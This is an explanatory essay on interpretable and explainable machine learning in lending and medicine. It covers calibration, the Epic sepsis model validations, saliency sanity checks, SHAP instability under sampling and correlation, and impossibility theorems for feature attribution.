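Interpretable models are even harder to substitute when the task involves language. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, shares Rudin's criticism of post-hoc methods but objects that "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Leonelli would instead limit what the language model does. In a decision about welfare benefits, it would only extract facts such as income and residency from the claimant's documents. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by explicit probabilities, would then be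 used to reach the conclusion, and the claimant could challenge any link in it.

Leonelli considers the step from text to variables unsolved, and that step still depends on a black box. But a claimant could check the variables it produces, because she knows her own income and where she lives. This would not work for judging whether an asylum seeker's story is credible, because reading the text is itself the difficult judgement.

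### Misreading a readable model

A person can read a model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. The asthma curve accurately showed how the model calculated risk, but a reader who took it as medical knowledge would have been misled. Caruana and colleagues stress that their models are not causal and that experts must work out why a curve has its shape.

*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) also points out that additive models with similar accuracy can have quite different curves. If income and debt are closely correlated, for example, one model may put most of the effect on income and another on debt. Rudin welcomes this because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. But a lender could also choose the model that looks best to a regulator, and a borrower refused under that model might have been approved under another.

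Interpretable models can also be too large to read in full. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, which is more charts than anyone will study. Caruana and colleagues instead sort the terms by how much each one raises a particular patient's risk and show the top few. Unlike LIME's coefficients, these terms are exact parts of the model's calculation, but a doctor who sees six of them still has only a partial account. Experiments are needed to determine how well doctors use even a complete one.

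### Paying for models that anyone can copy

Rudin regards money as the main obstacle to using interpretable models. A company can charge for every COMPAS score, but nobody would pay for three rules that fit on a card. A wrong score also does the company little harm, though a prisoner may serve extra years because of it. Rudin disputes some vendors' argument that secrecy stops people from gaming a score, because a well-designed score should be hard to raise without a real improvement, such as becoming more creditworthy.

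Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model that then becomes public, and expects universities and charities to build some of these models. A stricter proposal would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Rudin concedes that applying this ban too broadly could drive companies away from useful work. The ban would also require regulators to decide how close two models' accuracy must be to count as equal.

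A milder version would let organisations use black boxes but make them report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Under that rule, a lender that preferred a neural network with an AUC of 0.792 would have to train a good additive model and publish the result, rather than justify its choice only by comparison with logistic regression at 0.734.

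## The case for relying on tested performance instead

A third group of writers thinks evidence of how well a model predicts should settle whether to use it at all. If a lender publishes this evidence, people can judge its model without an explanation of any single score. These writers would let a hospital use a tool that nobody understands if careful tests show that it works. Without such tests, they don't think a readable formula or a faithful explanation is a good enough reason to use a tool.

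### Drugs whose mechanism nobody knows

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed this was false.

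Supporters of tested performance argue that where causal knowledge is patchy, as in much of medicine, a good trial is better evidence than an account of why something should work. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability but reports the opposing charge that prioritising it may be a "lethal prejudice", because a less accurate model misses more disease even if doctors can follow it easily.

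On this approach, a regulator would treat a model much like a drug. It would approve the model only for named uses, after tests on varied datasets and a trial against usual care, and hospitals would keep checking its accuracy afterwards. On this view, the mistake in the pneumonia project was to consider using a model that predicted deaths under usual care to decide whom to send home, because the data could not validate that use. But someone has to notice that predicting deaths under usual care and deciding whom to send home are different uses, and in that project the researchers noticed because they could read a rule about asthma.

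Some supporters also doubt that explanations add much. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic and colleagues argue that post-hoc accounts give users "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the black box better. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, recommends a narrower use for explanations: auditing and monitoring systems for flaws and biases. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) reviews the criticisms and finds no decisive argument for abandoning research into better explanation methods.

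The comparison with drugs sets a demanding standard, because a drug trial measures whether patients do better, while most tests of a model measure only whether its predictions are correct. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a 2026 editorial, warns that evidence of predictive discrimination, faithfulness or patient benefit cannot replace an evaluation of the other two.

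### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base the view on a theory of knowledge called computational reliabilism. It holds that a doctor is justified in believing a system's result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. If a black box that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable in this sense, the doctor may believe the dose is right without knowing how the system calculated it.

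Durán and Jongsma adopt four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Verification and validation compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis checks whether a result depends on core features of the model or is an artefact, for example of a poor simplification.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations shows how similar systems have fared.
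- Expert knowledge covers the judgement of specialists, which Durán and Jongsma consider especially important in medicine.

They also argue that post-hoc explanation only shifts the problem from trusting the model to trusting the explanation. If a second algorithm produces a heatmap to show how a skin cancer model works, the doctor has to believe that the heatmap represents the model. But the algorithm that drew it may be as opaque as the model and may leave out variables that matter.

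The reliabilist has a good objection to accepting a heatmap on sight, but it is weaker against a heatmap method that researchers have tested. By the reliabilist's own standard, a doctor can trust an opaque process with a good enough record. Researchers could establish such a record for a heatmap method by checking it on models whose workings they already know.

Durán and Jongsma are also not entirely consistent about transparency. In their abstract, they say computational reliabilism does not require it, but they later propose it as a further indicator of reliability and call it necessary, though not sufficient. In *Response to our reviewers*, they acknowledge that the most prominent worry their critics shared was about the theory's merits, particularly as an alternative to transparency.

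A doctor who is justified in believing an algorithm's result must still decide what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once for safety, while another waits for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects. Both can accept the same risk estimate but must still weigh the harms themselves. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, including this gap between trusting a result and being justified in acting on it.

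### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people hold machines to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. For example, a loan officer's stated reasons for refusing a loan may have little to do with what caused the refusal. In "choice blindness" experiments, psychologists asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most people did not notice and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the public's greater concern about algorithms to a mistaken belief that we understand how humans decide.

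Zerilli and colleagues want decision tools to come with explanations like those people give each other, which refer to beliefs and goals, rather than descriptions of the tools' internal architecture. Their argument therefore supports post-hoc explanation at least as much as it supports relying on tests alone.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that even if humans and AI systems were equally transparent, that would not justify treating them the same way. Human decision-making is opaque in much the same way from person to person, and people have long experience with it. AI systems differ widely in their data, design and goals, and change quickly, so they may discriminate in new ways that nobody knows to look for.

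This contrast fits AI systems as a class better than it fits a single credit model. A lender can run the same application through a fixed model twice and get the same score, or change one entry and see whether the score changes, but can't run these tests on a loan officer.

Another reply is that giving a reason affects what people do next. In follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments, people who had defended the swapped photograph tended to choose it when asked again. Other people also criticise those who act against their stated reasons, so a loan officer who cites short work experience for one refusal is under pressure to treat the next such applicant the same way. A LIME formula has no such effect on the model it describes, which goes on scoring applicants as before even if the formula is wrong.

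### Why an attribution cannot show that a risk is right

Tests have to measure what the decision depends on. If a doctor acts on a predicted risk, the tests must check whether the model's probabilities are well calibrated, which neither an attribution nor an AUC can show.

Suppose two hospital models, A and B, estimate the same patient's risk of death. Both add up contributions in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of death to the probability of survival. Model B doubles every number in model A, including the baseline, which is the average log-odds across patients.

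| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −3.0 | −6.0 |
| Age | +1.2 | +2.4 |
| Low blood pressure | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Normal oxygen level | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Total log-odds | −2.0 | −4.0 |
| Risk of death | 12 percent | 1.8 percent |

Log-odds of L correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−L)). If the hospital discharges patients whose risk is below 5 percent, it would keep this patient in if it used model A and send them home if it used model B.

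Each column is a perfectly faithful explanation and adds up exactly to its model's output. In both, age accounts for about 55 percent of the total size of the contributions. SHAP values behave the same way, since doubling a model's output doubles every difference that SHAP averages. Model B's contributions are larger, but a doctor can't tell from either explanation which size is correct.

The AUC does not distinguish the two models either, because doubling the log-odds leaves all patients in the same order of risk. Both models also give the same patients a risk of death above 50%, because doubling the log-odds never changes their sign.

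### Calibration curves and the Brier score

To find out which model is right, the hospital has to record what happens to its patients. Suppose it follows 3,000 patients in three groups of 1,000:

| Group | Risk, model A | Risk, model B | Observed deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 12 percent | 1.8 percent | 119 |
| Middle | 50 percent | 50 percent | 500 |
| High risk | 73 percent | 88 percent | 731 |

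A calibration curve plots each group's predicted risk on the horizontal axis and its observed rate on the vertical axis. A well-calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, as model A's do here. Model B's curve is flatter than the diagonal because its predictions are too low for the low-risk group and too high for the high-risk group. Real models predict many different risks, so analysts usually group patients by predicted risk, for example into tenths, or fit a smooth curve.

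The Brier score reduces the comparison to one number:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Here n is the number of patients, p is a patient's predicted risk, and y is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0. Model A scores 0.184 on these patients and model B scores 0.195.

The score also reflects how well a model separates patients. A model that gave everyone the average risk of 45 percent would score 0.248, though its single point would lie on the diagonal. For a group with the same predicted risk p and an observed rate o, the average squared error is

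$$(p-o)^2+o(1-o)$$

The first term measures miscalibration, and the second measures the variation in outcomes within the group. In the low-risk group, model B's miscalibration adds only about 0.010, even though the model understates the risk more than sixfold. A dangerous error about a fairly rare event can therefore barely change the Brier score, so the hospital should also look at the curve.

Once the hospital has the outcomes, it can repair model B by halving its log-odds. The order of the inputs in each explanation stays the same.

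### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis alert model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study led by Andrew Wong of the University of Michigan, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the hospitalisations. The model's AUC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. Its calibration was also poor, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

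At an alert threshold of 6, the model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases, and 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Of every 1,000 hospitalisations, about 70 would involve sepsis. The model would flag about 23 of these and miss 47, while raising about 170 false alarms.

Epic and the researchers had measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Results also varied across other outside tests of the original model, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

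The original model was a form of logistic regression, so complexity did not cause its failure. Epic's second version, released in 2022, combines many decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new model is harder to interpret, but it outperformed the old one at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84. Local training and other changes may account for much of the gain.

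The new model's performance still depended on the site, even though all four had adapted it to their own patients:

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases without a usable early score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13 percent | 30.1 percent |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25 percent | 9.8 percent |
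| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20 percent | 20.0 percent |

If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60 percent of its cases. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at finding infections patients already have when they arrive than those they develop in hospital. They advise every hospital to run its own validation. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new model, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

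*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a new sepsis model on 198,494 encounters at a Massachusetts health system without showing doctors the scores. The model's AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was used. Measured performance therefore depends on which outcome people choose to test against, and they have to justify that choice with something other than the test results.

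The model's scores run from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent risk. At every threshold, at most half of the flagged patients had sepsis. Dutta and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.05 for the definition of sepsis that the hospitals had used to train the model. If this is the usual measure, the average gap between predicted and observed risk, the predictions were off by about five percentage points, which is more than the overall sepsis rate of 2.9 percent.

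Neither 2026 study shows that the new model helps patients. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study in which outcomes may have improved after a hospital introduced alerts from an Epic sepsis model. The odds of death from sepsis fell by 44 percent in that study, but Dutta and colleagues consider it highly vulnerable to bias. It compared periods before and after the change and identified cases by billing codes. Doctors may also have begun to recognise milder cases. By the standard set for drugs, hospitals adopted both versions of the model too early.

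### Reporting uncertainty and declining to predict

A single probability does not show how much evidence supports it. If 120 of 1,000 similar past patients died, the data support a risk of roughly 10 to 14 percent. If 3 of 25 died, the estimate is again 12 percent, but the data are compatible with anything from about 4 to 30 percent. The attributions could be identical in both cases. Reporting the range would show the doctor how uncertain the estimate is. The model could also abstain when the range is too wide and leave the case to a person.

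Conformal prediction is one way to decide when a model should abstain. The developer sets aside past cases, measures the model's errors on them, and uses those errors to build a set of plausible outcomes for each new case. For a loan, the set might contain "repay", "default" or both, and the lender could send every applicant with both to a loan officer. If new cases resemble the old ones, the sets will include the true outcome at a rate the developer chooses, such as 90 percent. That rate is an average over many applicants and is not guaranteed for any one of them.

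Developers can raise a model's measured accuracy by having it abstain on hard cases, so a fair test also reports how many cases the model declined. The updated Epic model in effect abstains during a patient's first hour in hospital if no blood count is available, because Epic found that scores were too variable then. At Michigan, 30.1 percent of sepsis cases met the sepsis criteria within that hour and without a blood count. The model gave no usable warning for those patients, and the AUC of 0.82 excludes them.

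Few developers in medical imaging seem to quantify their models' uncertainty. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) lists uncertainty quantification among largely unexplored approaches. In lending, a model that declined to decide when uncertain would probably affect people with short credit histories most, since it has seen fewer borrowers like them. A loan officer would judge their applications instead, with the opacity that Zerilli and colleagues describe in human decisions.

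### Good scores for bad reasons

A model can pass a test by using information that will be useless or misleading in practice. The original Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert at that point adds little. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began.

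A better-designed test exposed this weakness without any post-hoc explanation. The new model passed most of the same test. Under the sepsis definition used in training, its AUC did not fall when Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before antibiotics or blood cultures. But it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactic acid test, another sign that doctors suspect sepsis.

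Someone has to suspect the shortcut before they can design such a test. In the COVID-19 X-ray study, saliency maps helped by suggesting what to test. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) reports that other researchers see explanations as a sanity check and consider some alternatives more efficient, such as preparing the data better or using software that detects unfamiliar cases.

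Outside validation can also miss a change in how a model works. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a 2026 review, points out that a model could stay accurate at a new clinic while relying on different features. It recommends checking both the model's accuracy and its explanations at the new site. A clinic that did this would know to test the model again if one of those features changed, for example when it replaced its scanner.

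### A track record and a single refusal

Huang and Grote distinguish the justification for using a model from a person's ability to contest one decision. Experts establish reliability by examining a model's overall record, and the public is entitled to assurance that they have done so. A person contesting a decision has to find the error in that particular case.

Suppose 95 of every 100 applicants a lender refuses would have defaulted and the other five would have repaid. If the lender tells all 100, truthfully, that its model is usually right, none of them can tell from this whether they are one of the five. A lender that sent only this assurance would also breach its legal duty to give the reasons or procedure behind each applicant's result.

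The lender may not know about the five either. It learns whether approved borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have done so. Its record is therefore weakest for refusals, which are the decisions people want to contest. It could approve a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay, but it would have to accept the losses from those who don't.

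Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that understanding why a decision is correct helps people contest it more than transparency does. In lending, this view, like Górski's proposal, would require the lender to defend how it treats applicants. The lender could cite repayment data in that defence, but the borrower would still need to know how the model had treated her.

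Durán and Jongsma say that patients need a doctor who can explain what the suggested treatments would mean for them, and that the doctor can do this without explaining the algorithm. The patient can then decline the treatment. A borrower who is refused a loan has no comparable choice, because the lender's decision stands unless she can show that something is wrong with it.

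## Whether an attribution tells the truth about the model

To contest a refusal, a borrower needs a true account of how the model treated her. Such an account is hard to check when nobody can interpret the model directly, because there is usually no correct answer to compare it with. Researchers have instead looked for signs of failure they can detect without knowing the answer. For example, an explanation is suspect if it stays the same when the model changes, or if computing it twice gives different results.

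### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, redrawing the map at each step. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so its map should look very different from the original. In a separate test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised the wrong labels.

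Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because they changed substantially when the model's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, failed because it produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. A method that combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM also failed.

Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several of the network's layers, the map this method produced still showed a recognisable bird, but the signs of its pixel values no longer bore any relation to those in the original map. Someone judging by eye would probably have accepted it. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which marks outlines without using any model, and its output closely resembled some saliency maps.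 A map that clearly outlines a bird may therefore reveal nothing about the network.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that whether a method passes the test depends on the images and the task. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and both objects for the comparison networks, so it passed, as plain gradients did. The paper still accepts that a useful map must depend on the model, but it finds that the test gives no reason to prefer either method.

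Passing is also a low bar. A map can change whenever the weights change and still misdescribe the network every time.

### Methods that disagree

Another check is to compare several methods' explanations of the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools in their work, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree. The data scientists said methods disagreed when they gave different top inputs, a different order, or opposite signs. They did not expect the numbers to match, since LIME and SHAP measure different things.

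The team then measured how much LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods disagreed with one another. On a network trained on seven facts about defendants, ten of the fifteen pairs sometimes ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on German loan data with twenty inputs, and stronger still on news text, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which large patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

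Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the loan example, the gradient for income is +0.30, because more income would raise the refused applicant's score. Her SHAP value for income is −0.125, because her low income pulled her score below the average. The sign measure that Krishna and colleagues use would count this as a disagreement, although both numbers are correct. Their results fit this reading. Plain gradients consistently agreed with smoothed gradients, and two methods that multiply the gradient by the input's value agreed with each other, but methods from one pair disagreed with methods from the other.

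But people who receive an explanation may not know which question it answers. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations for the same defendant and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the answers, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. They chose SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. A lender is equally free to pick whichever method produces the least embarrassing reasons.

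### Several SHAP answers for one case

SHAP can also give different values when it is run again on the same case. The software usually estimates the values by filling in missing inputs from a sample of past cases, often 100, and may try only some of the possible sets of inputs. A new sample gives slightly different values. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured this variation by running SHAP five times on the same model and case.

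In one case, a neural network rated a German loan applicant a bad risk with 94 percent probability. In one run, the top three inputs were the amount of credit, existing loans and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the state of the applicant's checking account and credit history. No input made the top three in more than three of the five runs, and existing loans ranged from second place to eleventh.

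This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same data, three inputs made the top three in at least four runs, and across all applicants the leading input differed in only 4.4 percent of pairs of runs. But on a larger credit dataset with 9,000 test cases, it differed in 42.9 percent. The SHAP values changed little, but a small change can reorder inputs with similar values. A lender that checked only the size of the changes would conclude that its explanations were stable, even though the first reason in many of its letters depended on the sample.

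Repeated runs give more consistent explanations when they use a larger sample of past cases. On the larger credit dataset, raising the sample from 100 to 1,600 cases cut the share of run pairs with different top-three inputs from 49 to 19 percent. On a small diabetes dataset, where the sample could include every training case, the differences almost disappeared. But a single run on the 9,000 credit cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, even with a sample of only 100.

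A fix that needs less computation replaces the sample with 100 typical cases found by clustering. Repeated runs then agree well with one another, but their results differ from those computed with all the training data. For a decision tree on the larger credit dataset, the top three inputs differed in 89 percent of comparisons, compared with 6 percent for random samples. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting how the values vary over several runs. A lender could apply this by citing only reasons that recur across runs.

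### When income and debt are correlated

More computation reduces sampling error, but it does not determine how SHAP should treat correlated inputs. So far, income and debt in the loan example have been independent. Suppose instead that 40 percent of people have low income and high debt, 40 percent have high income and low debt, and each of the other two groups contains 10 percent. The model's four scores stay the same, and the refused applicant still has low income, high debt and a score of 0.30.

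With nothing known about an applicant, the expected score is now

$$0.4\times0.30+0.4\times0.90+0.1\times0.60+0.1\times0.80=0.62$$

Four in five low-income people now have high debt, so learning that someone has a low income also means learning that she probably has high debt. The average score among low-income people is therefore 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.40. Among people with high debt, it is 0.36. If SHAP uses these conditional averages, income lowers the expected score by 0.22 when it comes first and by 0.06 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average of the two, −0.14. The value for debt is −0.18.

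A version that ignores the correlation draws each unknown input separately. Half of all people still have each level of income and of debt, so the results are again −0.125 and −0.225. Common software only partly ignores the correlation. It starts from the true mean of 0.62, but when one input is known, it fills in the other from the whole population.

| | Conditional averages | Common software | Each input drawn separately |
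|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Only low income known | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Only high debt known | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Both known | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| SHAP value, income | −0.14 | −0.11 | −0.125 |
| SHAP value, debt | −0.18 | −0.21 | −0.225 |

Debt counts for nearly twice as much as income in the common version, but only about 1.3 times as much with conditional averages. Hwang and colleagues point out that how to treat absent inputs is a modelling decision, so neither version is simply more accurate than the other.

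People who prefer to ignore the correlation want the explanation to describe what the model does with its inputs. A lender's model might ignore income and give everyone with low debt 0.80 and everyone with high debt 0.30. In the correlated population, conditional averages give the refused applicant −0.075 for income and −0.175 for debt, because a low income is evidence of high debt. The common version, which ignores the correlation, gives income zero. A lender in the United States that used conditional averages could therefore cite income as a reason for refusal when its model never scored income, which Regulation B forbids.

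Defenders of conditional averages object that the other versions depend on how the model scores combinations of inputs that hardly ever occur in real people. Suppose low income always went with high debt, and high income with low debt. A model that used only income and a model that used only debt could then agree on every real applicant's score, whether 0.90 or 0.30. The common version would attribute the refused applicant's whole shortfall of 0.30 to income under one model and to debt under the other. Günther and colleagues prove more generally that when two inputs always move together, the common version's values need not contain any information about real people's scores. Conditional averages would give −0.15 to each input under both models, which describes real people's scores but hides the difference between the two formulas.

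The common version more directly answers a borrower who wants to know what the lender's formula did with her data. Conditional averages suit someone who wants to know what each fact reveals about the likely score, but they are hard to compute because they require estimating how all the inputs vary together.

Cickovic and Serafino tested how much correlation between inputs matters in practice in *Explainability in machine learning*. The June 2026 post appeared on a blog where Bank of England staff publish their own views. They generated data with 50 inputs and an outcome that was a weighted sum of those inputs plus noise. In one version the inputs were independent, and in the other they were mildly correlated, with a median correlation of about 0.20. They trained four kinds of model on each version, ranked the inputs with SHAP, LIME and two other methods, and compared the rankings with the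 true weights, repeating the experiment 500 times.

The rankings almost matched the true ranking when the inputs were independent. When the inputs were correlated, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect. In many runs, one of the three most important inputs dropped out of the top ten.

This is worrying for anyone who uses attributions to learn what drives defaults. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because Cickovic and Serafino compared the explanations with the formula that generated the data, not with the models. If a random forest had learned to use one input in place of another, a faithful explanation would reflect that substitution and score badly on the test.

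One suggestion is to combine related inputs into groups and explain the groups. In the loan example, income and debt together account for −0.32 in both the conditional and the common version, so grouping removes the dispute. But the borrower no longer learns whether debt or income counted more.

### Retraining the model

When inputs such as income and debt are correlated, retraining a lender's model can also change the explanation. The old model may have relied mainly on income, while an equally accurate new one may rely mainly on debt. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that in this situation no ranking of inputs can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models, and put every pair of inputs in order at the same time.

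If income matters more than debt in one model and less in another, a faithful ranking of inputs by importance must differ between the two models. A ranking that stays the same either misdescribes one of the models or ranks the two inputs as tied. When two inputs are interchangeable, retraining the model reverses their order up to half the time. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

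One recommendation is to average SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models, which cuts the rate of flips below 1 percent but leaves interchangeable inputs tied. The average suits an analyst who wants to know which inputs generally predict default. It is less useful to a borrower who was refused a loan based on one particular model, because it may not describe that model. European law entitles her to an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", so the lender should explain the model it used, even if a retrained one would give different reasons.

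### A proof about SHAP and small changes

Even an exact SHAP value, computed for the right model, may not show a borrower whether a somewhat higher income would raise her score, which is often what she wants to know. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that for flexible models, no rule for reading a SHAP value is guaranteed to answer this question better than a coin toss.

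Suppose she applies some rule to her SHAP value to decide whether the score rises or falls with income near her current position. Let p be the rule's chance of being right in the worst case among models whose score rises, and q its chance in the worst case among models whose score falls. The theorem states that

$$p+q\le 1$$

Answering by coin toss, without using the explanation, gives p = q = ½, and always answering "rises" gives p = 1 and q = 0. The theorem also applies to other questions about how changing one input affects the model's output, such as whether it has any effect.

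It covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

The setting must also meet two conditions. First, the input must vary around the person's value, and the comparison population must include people further from that value than the change in question. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the person with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

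A SHAP value does not determine how a model's score responds to a small change in an input. If income is the only input, completeness forces the SHAP value to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. An applicant who scores 0.30 when the average is 0.55 therefore has a value of −0.25. A small increase in her income may raise her score in one model with these two numbers and lower it in another, since the average depends mostly on people whose incomes are far from hers. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same is true with more inputs. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, some model in the family has both.

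The theorem does not apply to a model known to be linear, where SHAP values do reveal the direction of each effect. Nor does it cover plain gradients, which give the right answer for sufficiently small changes. Even where the theorem applies, a lender can change the income and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many such queries are enough if the score cannot change faster than a known rate. In one of their examples, about 20,000 queries detect with over 90 percent probability whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels. By their formula, a single input would need only five queries, which a lender could easily run.

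A guarantee that fails in the worst case might still hold for most models in use, so the team also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, computed attributions for 20 cases, and checked them by changing the inputs directly. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

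The experiments used a more positive attribution as a sign that raising the input would raise the output. The loan example shows why this fails, since the refused applicant's SHAP value for income is negative although more income would help her. A careful reader would take into account that her income is low. So the experiments show that a common way of reading SHAP values is unreliable, but they do not test better ways. The theorem covers every way of reading the value, including ones that take her income into account, but only in the worst case.

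### What an explanation rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether an explanation can be used to answer a chosen question. Günther and colleagues set the weaker requirement that an explanation should reveal something about the model's behaviour that the score alone does not.

Their definition starts from what the recipient already knows about the kind of model in use, written as a set F of possible models. Once she sees her score, she can discard every model in F that would have given her a different one. The remaining models form the set F_predict. Once she sees the explanation, she can also discard models that would have produced a different explanation, which leaves F_explain. Now draw a random sample S of other people and list the patterns of scores that the remaining models could give them. The explanation is informative if, for some sample size,

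$$\Pr_S\bigl(F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

The symbols after the bar restrict the models to the people in the sample. The condition requires some chance that the explanation rules out a pattern of scores that was possible before.

The loan model meets this standard. Suppose again that the four kinds of applicant are equally common, and that the refused applicant knows this and knows that the model has only four scores, all between 0 and 1. From her own score of 0.30 alone, she can infer nothing about the other three. Her SHAP values of −0.125 for income and −0.225 for debt add up to −0.35, so the mean must be 0.65 and the other three scores must total 2.30. The difference between the SHAP values implies that the score for low income and low debt is 0.20 higher than the score for high income and high debt. Since no score exceeds 1, she would get at least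 0.75 with low debt and at least 0.55 with high income, so either change alone would clear the cutoff of 0.50.

She can work this out only because she knows how simple the model is. If she knew only that the score varies smoothly with her inputs, she could infer nothing about anyone else's score, even from an exact gradient. A gradient is the slope at a single point, and changing a smooth function only in a tiny region around that point can give it any slope there without altering its values at any finite set of other points. For example, a ripple only 0.001 high can change the slope by 1 if it is narrow enough.

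Limiting the curvature, or how quickly the slope can change, solves the problem. Limiting only the slope does not, because the slope could still change abruptly close to her current position. Suppose her score falls by 0.50 per step of debt at that position, and the slope cannot change by more than 1 over a full step. Reducing her debt by a fifth of a step must then raise her score by 0.08 to 0.12.

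Günther and colleagues prove similar pairs of results for other methods:

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Smooth functions, even with bounded slope | Functions with bounded slope and curvature |
| SHAP values | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
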